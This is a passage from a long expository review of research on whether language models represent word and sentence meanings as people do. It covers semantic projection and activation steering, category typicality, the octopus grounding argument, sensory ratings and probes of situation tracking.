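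### How the scales fit together

People's ratings on different scales are correlated. For example, if people call something soft, they also tend to call it kind. In the 1950s, psychologists found that three dimensions accounted for most of the variation across dozens of scales: how good, how strong and how active something is. A model with human-like semantic structure should therefore reproduce both the ratings on each scale and the correlations between scales.

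Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for these links in input embeddings, the embeddings that a model starts from. They projected 301 words onto 28 scales in Google's Gemma 3 models, and the results correlated with people's ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7. Scales that went together in people's ratings also tended to go together in the embeddings. When they applied a transformation that makes directions in the space more independent, the match with people's ratings fell by about a fifth, so the overlap between scales was evidently part of the meaning and not just noise.

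Input embeddings don't depend on context. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied the middle layers instead. They surveyed 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, who rated 360 words on 32 scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers then put each word into four prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the model's activations from one layer. They did the same for ten pairs of opposites per scale and used the average difference between opposites as that scale's axis. This is semantic projection again, with a modern model's activations in place of fixed word embeddings.

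In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, the projections correlated positively with people's ratings on all 32 scales, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. The small model did slightly better than the large one, and two Qwen models gave similar results. The angles between the axes, measured by their cosine, also matched the survey. The cosine is 1 when two axes point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. When it was high, people's ratings on the two scales generally rose and fell together.

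The first three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the 32 axes in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model, compared with about 9% if all the axes were at right angles. Together, these dimensions spanned much the same space as the three main dimensions of the survey, but only the first closely matched its counterpart, running from good to bad in both people and models. The earlier study had found something similar in Gemma, where the second dimension was closer to "bland versus colourful" than to "weak versus strong".

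### Pushing a word along an axis

All these results are correlations, so they don't show whether models use this structure when they answer, as premise 3 requires. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use the representations they studied when it writes ordinary text. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the definition task to four other kinds of inference and argues that models do rely on such structure.

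Kozlowski and Boutyline tested the matter with an intervention. They asked a model whether it associated a word, say "piano", more with "soft" or "hard", and recorded the probability of each answer. Then they asked again while pushing the activations for "piano" along a different axis, such as the one from "ugly" to "beautiful". If $w$ is the word's activation, $\lVert w\rVert$ its length and $\hat f$ the direction of the push, the new activation is

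$$w'=w+0.33\,\lVert w\rVert\,\hat f$$

The push also moves the word along every other axis that is not at right angles to the first. For the soft–hard axis $\hat g$, at an angle $\theta$ to $\hat f$, the word's new position is

$$w'\cdot\hat g=w\cdot\hat g+0.33\,\lVert w\rVert\cos\theta$$

With a cosine of 0.3, for example, the word moves along the second axis by about a tenth of its own length. This follows from geometry and holds for any two directions in any model. The model's answers also changed, which geometry alone does not guarantee. Pushing a word along one axis shifted its ratings on the others roughly in proportion to the cosine between the axes. Ratings on axes at right angles to the push changed little, although every push was equally strong.

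This is direct evidence for premise 3, at least for the task of rating words. The researchers changed only the activations of the word itself, not those at the position where the model chooses its answer, so the answer could shift only if later layers used the altered representation. The side effects would follow the cosines in any model that uses its own geometry, even if that geometry were very different from people's. The side effects are human-like because the cosines also match the links between scales in the survey, which is a separate finding.

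The effects were roughly ten times smaller in the 70B model, even on the axis the researchers pushed along. They attribute this to the larger model being harder to steer. Another possible reason is that they intervened halfway through the layers, when the model may already have passed information about the word to other positions. The result is strongest for small models, and it comes from rating things such as a piano, which is a very different task from planning a rescue.

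Axes of meaning such as safe–dangerous, true–false and good–bad may lie largely in the same few dimensions of a model's activations. Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that this could make them easier to monitor and control. It also means that trying to make a model safer by adjusting its activations towards "safe" is likely to change its judgments of what is good or true.

### Sorting things into categories

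One early comparison used a database in place of people's judgments. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) compared 21 models with WikiData, a large public collection of facts. It used existing embeddings of WikiData, which place connected items close together. The study used 16,000 of 20,000 common English words to find the rotation that best fitted a model's embeddings onto the database's. It then applied the same rotation to the other 4,000 words and counted a word as a success if its counterpart in the database was among the 50 items nearest to where it landed.

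The best model, a version of GPT-3, succeeded more than 60% of the time on one of the three sets of database embeddings, compared with 1.25% for guessing. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family. Words with several meanings were harder to place. One model, OPT-6.7B, succeeded 75% of the time on words with one meaning and 61% of the time on words with four or more.

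Christiansen and colleagues overstated this result when they considered it strong evidence that models organise concepts as people do, and even that they partly understand language. A region of 50 words out of 4,000 is fairly broad, and a model could often hit it by capturing roughly what kind of thing a word refers to. WikiData also records agreed facts, not how people group concepts in their heads. The workshop version had a more accurate title, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*.

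*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 models, of up to 72 billion parameters, with human data from three classic psychology studies from the 1970s. The researchers digitised these studies, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture, fruit and birds. They then sorted each model's embeddings into groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that is given only the number of groups and places each item close to the centre of its group. Finally, they calculated the adjusted mutual information between these groups and the human categories, which measures how much information an item's computed group gives about its human category, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

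The score averaged about 0.55 in each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec, which dates from 2013 and has one fixed embedding per word, came close to the large models. A program can apparently learn broad categories just from which words occur together. In a model the team followed through training, most of the agreement appeared within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

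The exact scores may be unreliable. In the main text, the average for input embeddings is about 0.45, but an appendix lists scores for the three psychology studies separately, and no language model there exceeds 0.3. The broad finding is better supported, because Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different materials and a different method.

### Is a robin more of a bird than a penguin?

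Shani and colleagues also had people's typicality ratings for the same items. They calculated the cosine between the embeddings of each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". (The captions of their results tables describe a slightly different measure, closeness to the centre of the group.) They then checked whether the items closest to "bird" were the ones people rated most typical. The table gives some of the rank correlations for input embeddings, with a column for each of the three psychology studies.

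| System | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Most of the models that generate text scored below 0.2. The match with typicality was usually even weaker in the layers that best separated the categories. The researchers conclude that models learn category boundaries but miss the structure within categories.

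The table's results give reason to suspect the measure. Word2Vec scores higher than Llama 3.1 70B, but it probably doesn't better represent what makes a typical bird, since it doesn't even distinguish a river bank from a savings bank. Word2Vec stores everything it learns about a word in that word's embedding, whereas a transformer's input embedding is only the start of a long computation. Llama's tokenizer also splits the average item into about two tokens, so the researchers had to average the tokens' embeddings. For the later layers, they used the sentence "This is a robin", which doesn't specifically require a model to compute how typical robins are. The layer that groups all birds most tightly may also be the worst place to look for differences among them.

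Models do better when the test uses sentences. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared the probabilities that models assigned to pairs of sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", using Italian categories. One sentence in each pair contained an example that people readily think of, and the other contained one they seldom think of. Models were better at favouring the more available example when the two differed widely in availability. Llama 3.1 70B, which scored between 0.12 and 0.16 in the table, was the most accurate model here, and its accuracy rose by almost 20% from the closest pairs to the most distinct.

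Researchers can also ask models directly about categories and their features. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) had models estimate how likely a member of a category is to have a certain feature, and how likely something with that feature is to belong to the category. The correlations with people's estimates ranged from 0.38 to 0.85 for the first question and from 0.34 to 0.77 for the second, depending on the model. These estimates differ from typicality ratings but draw on closely related knowledge, since a robin is a typical bird partly because it has the features that most birds have and few other animals do.

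The wide range in those results suggests that they depend on the model as well as the measure. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) gives an example from ratings of how concrete words are. People rated "bicycle" 6.81 and "bid" 3.42. A small model with three billion parameters rated them 4.73 and 4.50, barely distinguishing them. GPT-4o rated them 7 and 2.96, exaggerating the difference.

Models still have trouble with borderline cases of a word's meaning. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) examined whether models can judge if an ordinary term covers a particular item, as courts must when the wording of a rule is in dispute. It compared models with 1,346 people on 138 items and concluded that large-scale pretraining is not enough to prepare models for this work. Following an instruction can require the same kind of judgment. Someone who says "clear the furniture out of the hall" certainly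 means the chairs but may not mean the rug.

The way typicality was measured probably explains much of the gap that Shani and colleagues found, since Llama 3.1 70B appears almost insensitive to typicality by one method and reasonably sensitive to it by another. The next step is to have current models rate the same 1,049 items in words, as people did.

### Are human categories less efficient?

Shani and colleagues offer a more general explanation for their results. Any way of grouping things involves a compromise. A few large groups are simple but lump unlike things together, while many small groups preserve the differences at the cost of more detail. The researchers express this compromise as a single score, in which lower is better:

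$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{\log_2 n-\frac1n\sum_c n_c\log_2 n_c}_{\text{complexity}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2}_{\text{distortion}}$$

There are $n$ items, $n_c$ of them in group $c$. Complexity is how many bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight animals, it is 0 bits with a single group, 1 bit with two groups of four, and 3 bits with eight groups of one. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding $e_i$ and the centre $\bar e_c$ of its group, so it falls as the groups become tighter. The number $\beta$ controls the relative weight of complexity and distortion, and the researchers set it to 1.

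The groups computed from models' embeddings consistently scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues infer that models' embeddings favor efficient compression, whereas people keep messier concepts because these are more useful for flexible thinking.

The comparison favours the models because k-means chooses its groups to keep distortion low in the embedding space, and the score measures distortion in that same space. The people who supplied the human categories grouped things for other reasons. They call both a lamp and a sofa furniture because of what people do with them at home. K-means groups would therefore probably score better even if a model's embeddings matched human similarity judgments very well. The score also failed to predict how well 13 instruction-tuned models did on a broad multiple-choice exam (correlation −0.20, well within chance). This explanation has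 much less support than the findings on categories and typicality, which do not depend on it.

### The same concept in different tasks

In experiments by Suresh and colleagues, GPT-3's arrangement of 30 tools and reptiles changed from task to task, while people's stayed much the same. This result is sometimes hard to reconcile with the close matches reported elsewhere, but GPT-3 agreed with people very well on some tasks.

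For the feature lists, the researchers first asked GPT-3 to describe each item, which produced 580 different features. They then asked whether each item had each feature, such as whether an alligator has wheels. The arrangement based on these answers accounted for 89% of the variance in the arrangement based on people's feature lists and 89% in the one based on people's ratings. GPT-3's ratings accounted for only 51% of the variance in people's ratings and 14% of that in people's triplet choices. The model evidently contained the relevant knowledge, but the rating task did not elicit it. Prompting some models to reason step by step brought their results closer to people's, but made only some of them more consistent across tasks.

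This kind of inconsistency could lead a model to follow instructions badly even if its knowledge is good on average. For example, a household robot might list "fire hazard" as a feature of candles but still put a lit candle on the shelf beneath the curtains when told to tidy up.

Newer models may be more consistent. When Xu and colleagues varied the examples in the definition task, the distances between concepts in Llama 3 70B changed very little. The distances obtained with 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with those obtained with 120, and even a single example gave a correlation of 0.80. But they changed only the examples, whereas Suresh and colleagues changed the task. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes a more direct test, in which a model first uses a concept to produce something and later judges a case involving the same concept. The test measures how often the two uses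 agree, compared with chance. A model would score lower if it listed penguins as birds and later denied that a penguin is a bird.

### Word associations vary less in models

People also differ from one another, and here models fall short in a different way. In a word association task, a participant sees a word and replies with the first word that comes to mind. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) used 490 words that had each received responses from about 100 people, and prompted three instruction-tuned models for a response to each word 100 separate times.

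People gave 38.4 different first responses to the average word, while Mistral 7B gave 14.5, Llama 3.1 8B 6.8 and Qwen2.5 32B only 1.4. For "beach", people gave 30 different words, and 47% of people gave "sand". Qwen gave "sand" every time. The models' figures are for their usual temperature, the setting that controls how readily a model picks less probable words. Doubling the temperature raised Mistral's number of different responses to 33.8, but made its responses less like the ones people commonly give. It raised Qwen's number only to 2.6.

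In other respects, the models' associations followed human patterns. Rare words tended to prompt more common ones, and abstract words more concrete ones. Qwen usually gave the most popular human responses, which led Rodriguez and colleagues to compare it to a single, highly typical person.

That comparison points to a weakness in the design, which compares 100 different people with one model asked 100 times. One person asked about "beach" 100 times might well say "sand" repeatedly, so the model's lack of variety is poor evidence that its word meanings differ from an individual's. Instruction tuning may also have narrowed its responses. The lack of variety matters more when one model serves many people, because the most popular association is usually a good guess at what a speaker has in mind but will regularly be wrong for people who meant something less common.

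## Meaning learned from text without seeing or acting

The comparisons so far concern how meanings relate to one another, such as robins to penguins or pianos to softness. A person also knows which object on the table is the knife and how it feels to hold one. Most of the models described above learned from text alone, without seeing or handling objects. Some researchers conclude that the words these models produce mean nothing. Others reply that relations among concepts make up most of meaning. Whoever is right, experiments can test which parts of human meaning a model learns from text and which it gets wrong.

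### Reference, grounding and conceptual role

Reference is the link between a word and what it picks out, as "the knife" picks out a particular object in a kitchen. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) describes asking students what "red" means. One usually answers that it is a colour, and others mention wavelengths or the cells of the eye. A small child knows none of this but can still pick out red things easily, because they have seen things that people call red.

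Grounding is a connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they are about. Seeing red things grounds a child's word "red", and handling cutlery grounds "knife". Reference doesn't always need this kind of contact, since people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it.

The conceptual role of a word is the part its concept plays in thinking, including its relations to other concepts and the conclusions it supports. The role of "knife" includes its relations to blades and cutting, and the conclusion that a toddler shouldn't have a knife. A person could learn all of this from a book, so conceptual role is the aspect of meaning that a text-only model has the best chance of acquiring.

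### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), made the best-known argument that text alone is not enough to learn meaning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English at first and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

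The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it repeats a compliment that B used to send after similar messages. A accepts this only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus can't offer anything useful.

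The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between an expression and something outside language, namely what a speaker uses the expression to get across. Bender and Koller call this the communicative intent.
2. Text contains only the expressions.
3. A learner cannot work out the relation from the expressions alone, however good it is at finding patterns.
4. A system trained only on text therefore learns no meaning, and sooner or later its behaviour will give it away.

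In symbols, with $E$ for the set of expressions and $I$ for the set of intents, meaning is a set of pairs

$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

and understanding an expression $e$ is finding the intent $i$ that goes with it. The octopus sees only $E$. Bender and Koller also separate the intent from the conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use the expression. The two correspond roughly to intended and literal meaning, and Bender and Koller hold that text alone teaches neither.

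The prediction about behaviour has not held up well. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem in 2019, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!", but current chatbots give usable answers. Language models are trained on survival guides, physics textbooks and accounts of bear attacks, while the octopus had only two people's conversations to learn from. The argument also covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Chatbots fall partly outside it because their later training uses human judgments, which carry some information about what people want.

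In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière drop that prediction from the story. They suppose that A might never notice the switch, whatever the topic, and ask whether the messages would then mean anything to the octopus. The problem in their title is how a model's internal vectors could be about anything in the world. Their version of the story is harder to refute because no behaviour counts against it. For the same reason, it matters less for instruction following. An octopus that always gave the right advice about bears would save A's life, whether or not the messages meant anything to the octopus.

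### Replies to the octopus

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill reject the first step of the argument. They hold that meaning comes mainly from conceptual role, and give postage stamps as an example. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, make them too small to see or larger than a house, or sell and track them entirely online. These stamps would have almost nothing in common that a person could see or touch, but they would all be stamps because of how they relate to letters, payment and delivery. A model that has learned that people affix stamps to letters to have them delivered has therefore acquired part of the concept. The same goes for many abstract words with no direct grounding in perception, such as "justice" and "prime number".

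Researchers can look for conceptual role because it consists of relations among a system's internal states. Piantadosi and Hill point to the match between distances among these states in models and people's similarity judgments, including work by Grand and colleagues on placing animals by size and danger. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual role has traditionally also required a thinker to draw the right inferences and combine concepts correctly. For example, a system could represent "knife" as close to "scissors" without being able to infer that a knife lying under a cloth can still cut the hand that grabs the cloth.

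Some critics reject the reply altogether. Conceptual role works best for logical words like "and", whose meaning consists largely of rules for reasoning with them, but *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) denies that even a model's "and" has any meaning. Relations among words can also fail to settle what a whole set of them refers to. Someone could read that the heart is on the left and that most people write with the right hand, and still not know which side is which until somebody pointed.

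Another reply accepts that words need reference but denies that each speaker must establish it. People can refer to the mathematician Peano because earlier speakers used the name for him and others passed it on. Koch uses this idea in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* to argue that the words of language models can refer too. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue similarly that models may inherit reference from the community whose texts they learn from.

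The vectors might also be about the world because their arrangement matches it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus story is most persuasive if only causal contact with things can ground a representation. If a matching structure can ground one, a text-only model's representations could be about the world. There is some evidence of such a match. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a program can map word embeddings from language models onto embeddings from vision models accurately enough to find the right visual concept from the text alone.

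*Psycholinguistic Word Features* cites an estimate that a learner needs to ground only about 1% of words, or some 400, in experience before definitions can convey the rest. If words and images are already arranged in the same way, a few hundred links between them might be enough to match the rest.

The instruction "pick up the knife carefully" shows how these views differ. On Bender and Koller's view, a text-only model has no link from "the knife" to the object on the table, or from "carefully" to a way of moving. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, it can still understand much of the instruction, including that "carefully" means holding the knife by the handle, keeping the edge away from people and not hurrying, because text describes all of this. Inherited reference would make the model's word "knife" refer to knives, but would not help a robot find one. A matching structure would be more useful,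 since an engineer could connect a camera and have the right concept respond to the right object, though none of these would specify how hard the robot should grip.

Researchers disagree about the philosophical question of whether a model trained only on text can understand language. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language technology, about half agreed that it could, in some non-trivial sense. The survey article also reports Pavlick's view that the question is ultimately empirical and that researchers should settle it by examining models' representations.

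### What text conveys about the senses and the body

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, ran the most detailed test. (A different Xu led the team that studied definitions.) They used existing ratings of about 4,442 English words. In one collection, 829 people had rated words on seven features not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete something is. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience each concept through six senses, including the sense of what happens inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers put nearly the same questions to four models from 2023.

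When the researchers asked ChatGPT how much it experienced a word by sensing or moving, it kept answering that it had no body, so they had to ask how much "human beings" experience it instead. The answers are in effect predictions about people, which may be better or worse than the concepts the model uses in other tasks.

The researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table counts the features on which they did not detect lower agreement.

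| Features | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The totals fall steeply, but GPT-4 accounts for all six successes on the senses and movement. On vision, touch and actions of the hand and arm, its ratings agreed with individual people's ratings more than those people agreed with each other. A model can often do this just by predicting the average rating, which smooths out individual quirks. The study also had only 105 pairs of people for each sense and 196 for each kind of movement, compared with 22,730 for each of the other features, so a small shortfall by GPT-4 was harder to detect on the senses and movement. Compared with people's average ratings, GPT-4 scored 0.93 on pleasantness, 0.76 on touch and 0.66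 on actions of the hand and arm.

Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movements in writing, perhaps because everyone already knows how to make them. For example, a recipe includes the step of chopping the onion but not how to curl the fingers away from the blade. Colour is easier to learn from language than movement is. Studies of people born blind or with very little sight have found that they represent colours much as sighted people do.

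Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 had learned from images and text, and GPT-3.5 from text only. GPT-4's advantage was largest on the features that people associate most with vision, and the strength of that association explained about 70% of the variation in the advantage. For Google's Gemini and its text-only predecessor PaLM, the figure was 26%. But the newer models differed from the older ones in much more than their training on images. DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, did about as well as GPT-4, so a model can reach that level without images.

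The more recent *Psycholinguistic Word Features* used the same two collections, without the ratings for movement, to test GPT-4o and several smaller models from Meta, Google and others. The models again agreed with people much less on the senses, and those that could process images did no better on vision than the rest. Some ratings varied widely between models. People rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste, GPT-4o rated it 4.49, and the small Gemma 2 9B rated it 0.01. Lack of tasting can't explain Gemma's rating, because GPT-4o has never tasted a lemon either.

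*Words that make SENSE* (2026) tested invented words, which a model could not have read about. It predicted their sensory ratings from their embeddings and compared the predictions with how often people chose each word for a given sense. The two agreed fairly well for hearing (a correlation of 0.69) and sight (0.56), but showed no reliable relation for smell, the head or the mouth. Text evidently carries some sensory information even in the pieces that words are made of.

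### Objects seen and objects described

A model must consider each sense when it rates them separately, but it can ignore the senses when it judges similarity. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave two models the odd-one-out task with the 1,854 THINGS objects, using the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged. GPT-3.5 received a short description of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which handles images and text, received photographs, as the people had.

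The researchers then fitted an embedding to each set of choices, as described earlier, and kept 66 dimensions to match the human embedding. Most of the dimensions were easy to name. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. The human embedding had dimensions for red, white and black and for shapes such as tubes, which GPT-3.5's lacked. Gemini's had some for shape and texture but none for particular colours. Both models split categories more finely than people did, for example by separating wild animals from livestock.

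People also drew on more dimensions for each object. The human embedding needed 7 to 13 dimensions per object to predict people's choices nearly as well as it did with all of them, while the GPT-3.5 embedding needed 3 to 8 to do the same for GPT-3.5's choices. In one kind of disagreement, people grouped two objects because both were red, while GPT-3.5 grouped objects by their function. This resembles the failure that Summers Stay reported with strawberries and red birds.

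The descriptions given to GPT-3.5 came mostly from dictionary definitions, which rarely mention colour, while the people were looking at photographs, so the model's choices don't show that it didn't know the colours of things. Du and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions of the actual pictures bring a model's choices closer to people's, and they expect that telling it to attend to colour would help too. Part of the gap therefore comes from what the model took into account in this task.

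The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of vision, because the two models came from different companies and were trained on different data. Gemini's embedding put fewer objects in the right category (78%) than GPT-3.5's (83%) or the human one (87%). Both models are now several generations old, and among the 77 more recent models that Studdiford and colleagues compared, training on images made little difference to representational alignment.

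### Living things, feelings and other people

Instructions often concern people as well as objects, and text about people might leave out something other than sights and movements. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) used brain recordings to look for such gaps. A speaker told eight stories in Mandarin, about an hour in all, while a scanner measured the magnetic fields of the speaker's brain. Later, 22 listeners heard recordings of the stories in the scanner.

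Twenty other people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten dimensions. These included perception, movement, time, emotion, socialness (how much a word has to do with relations between people) and animacy (how much it has to do with living beings). The researchers used the ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity, then used that prediction to predict the listeners' activity. The contribution of meaning was the gain over a prediction from the sounds of speech alone:

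$$\text{gain}=R^2_{\text{sound and meaning}}-R^2_{\text{sound}}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the listeners' brain activity that the prediction accounts for. The models' ratings produced about as large a gain as people's, and all of them beat random ratings. But the models' individual dimensions contributed in different patterns across the brain than people's did. Animacy was furthest from the human pattern, and emotion overlapped with it least. Larger models did no better on emotion than small ones. Hong and colleagues conclude that the biggest gaps are in animacy, emotion and socialness, which people learn about by living among others.

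The evidence for a gap in socialness is thinner than for the other two. One test measured whether a model's ratings on a dimension explained activity in listeners' brains that people's ratings did not. This was true of two of the five models for socialness, all five for emotion, and three for causality, which isn't among the three main gaps. Such a result shows that the model's ratings differ from people's, but it is hardly a defect for them to explain brain activity that people's ratings miss.

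Models may also judge emotion well despite the lack of improvement. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 already matched people's average ratings of pleasantness at 0.90, almost as well as GPT-4, so there was little room to improve. The emotion gap in the brain data was also nearly the same size in every model. It could come from something all the models lack, or from the brain study's treatment of emotion, the only dimension rated on a scale with negative numbers. The brain study involved one speaker, and it used the brain data to compare people's ratings with the models' ratings, not with the models' activations.

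In *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) listed the nearest neighbours of the value words "dignity", "fairness" and "well-being" in three sets of embeddings, the newest from OpenAI. Most neighbours in the OpenAI set were sensible, such as "decency" and "honor" for "dignity". But "farness" was among the five closest to "fairness", ranked above "rightful" and "unjust". The closest to "well-being" was "wellfare", a misspelling or old spelling, and "fellness", an old word for cruelty, ranked above "welfare".

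OpenAI's embedding model places "farness" near "fairness", which few people would do, so it does differ from human meaning here. The difference probably comes from spelling, since the model builds words from pieces and the researchers entered each word on its own. They collected no neighbours from people for comparison. The embedding model is also separate from the chatbots that people instruct, so we can't infer from its neighbours how a chatbot interprets "be fair".

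In 2023 and early 2024, Khamassi and colleagues also asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot three questions that mentioned dignity explicitly, such as whether a policeman violated a man's dignity by ordering him off the pavement. All three answered well every time. They then gave the chatbots four scenarios in which the problem was implicit or indirect. In one, a man had put a fish in his freezer before going on holiday, and the electricity failed for a week while he was away. The chatbots were asked for a recipe for the fish with pineapple. Copilot warned that the fish might be unsafe. ChatGPT and Gemini didn't, although both could explain the danger of refrozen food when asked about it.

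Across the four scenarios and three chatbots, there was one clear success out of twelve, and Gemini gave mixed results on two more. Some of the marking is debatable. In one scenario, a family has its two servants take turns holding up a corner of a sunshade, and asks how often they should swap. The researchers count a simple timetable as a failure to see that the family is using people as poles, but they didn't put the question to people, many of whom might also have proposed a timetable. The fish scenario is a fairer test, because almost anyone who noticed the power cut would mention it. The chatbots are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The results are still useful because they show that the chatbots had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it when the request was about something else.

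### Which gaps matter for which instructions

A model's lack of senses matters little for instructions about text. If a user asks a model to shorten the second paragraph of a letter, that paragraph is part of the model's input, so the model can work on it directly. Bender and Koller accept that people's intents can concern abstract worlds such as computer file systems. They define the meaning of a Java program as the relation between its input and output, and imagine a model trained on a huge amount of code but never shown any of it running. A software assistant that runs its own programs, however, receives their output. The lack of senses matters only for requests such as choosing restful colours for a chart.

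Ratings are a poor guide to physical action. GPT-4's fairly good ratings for the hand and arm reflect which words people associate with their hands, not whether a robot running on the model could pick up a knife. Text can supply a sensible plan for picking it up, but the robot also has to see where the handle is, judge the force and notice when the knife begins to slip. For that it needs sensors and practice, much as the simulated agents that Lake and Murphy discussed could not walk southwest without practising. Even a robot that interprets "carefully" exactly as its owner meant could cut someone if it lacks these physical skills.

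When instructions involve people, the difficulty is more often in noticing relevant details. Suppose a user mentions, while asking about moving furniture, that their grandmother was born in the house. Later the user writes, "Tell my grandmother that we're selling the house, and keep it short." A model that rates the words "grandmother" and "house" just as people do could still write two brisk lines about the completion date. To write the message the user wants, it has to connect the earlier remark with the request.

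## Sentence meanings: roles, combinations and situations

"Move the red file into the blue folder" and "Move the blue file into the red folder" contain the same eight words but describe different actions. A model could represent the meanings of "red", "file" and "folder" exactly as people do and still move the wrong file. Premise 2 is that models also represent sentences and situations in a human-like way, and premise 3 is that they use these representations. On both premises, the evidence is more mixed for sentences and situations than for single words.

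### What a sentence adds to its words

A sentence describes who did what to whom. Linguists call the one who acts the agent and the one acted on the patient. These are thematic roles. In "the lawyer saved the author", the lawyer is the agent and the author is the patient. The roles are the same in "the author was saved by the lawyer", even though the author comes first. In the sentences about files, word order also determines which colour goes with which object and where the file should end up.

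Many instructions contain a negation, and the reader has to work out its scope, meaning the part of the sentence it applies to. "Don't delete the drafts that Sam signed" and "Delete the drafts that Sam didn't sign" use nearly the same words, but "not" applies to the deleting in the first and to the signing in the second. The first is therefore an instruction to keep the signed drafts, and the second to delete the unsigned ones.

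Sentences also describe situations and changes in them. After someone follows the instruction "Move the red file to the blue folder", the file is in the blue folder and no longer in its old one, although the instruction doesn't refer to the old folder. If the next instruction is to delete the blue folder, following it also deletes the red file.

Averaging word embeddings loses the order of the words. Multiplying them number by number loses it too, as Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki point out in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (2025). The tensor product preserves order by multiplying every number in one embedding by every number in the next, but each added word multiplies the size of the result. With 300 numbers per word, a three-word sentence needs $300^3$, or 27 million, numbers.

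Transformers learn how to combine words by training on text, not by following rules their designers wrote, so it is an open question whether they do it consistently. A person who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", but a transformer might handle only the more familiar of the two.

### Keeping track of what has changed

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) provided the first clear evidence that language models track a changing situation. It used two fairly small models, BART and T5, and short texts about seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text first stated what every beaker held, as in "the first beaker has 2 green", and then gave human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix the contents. The researchers trained the models further on these texts to predict the next instruction, but the training data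 never included what the beakers held afterwards.

They then trained a linear probe to read each beaker's final contents from the model. For beaker $b$, they averaged the model's representations of the words that had stated its *initial* contents, which gives a vector $h_b$. They also had the model represent every possible answer, such as "the first beaker has 1 red", as a vector $e_{v,c}$ for volume $v$ and colour $c$. The probe learns a matrix $W$ and a vector $a$, and picks the answer with the highest score:

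$$(\hat v,\hat c)=\arg\max_{v,c}\; e_{v,c}^{\top}\,(W h_b+a)$$

This test is demanding because the probed words are still "2 green" even if someone later empties the beaker. The probe can succeed only if later sentences have changed the model's representation of those words.

| What the prediction is based on | Single beakers right | All beakers right |
|---|---|---|
| T5, with general and beaker training | 75.5% | 14.3% |
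| BART, with general and beaker training | 75.0% | 7.6% |
| A model with beaker training only | 62.8% | 1.5% |
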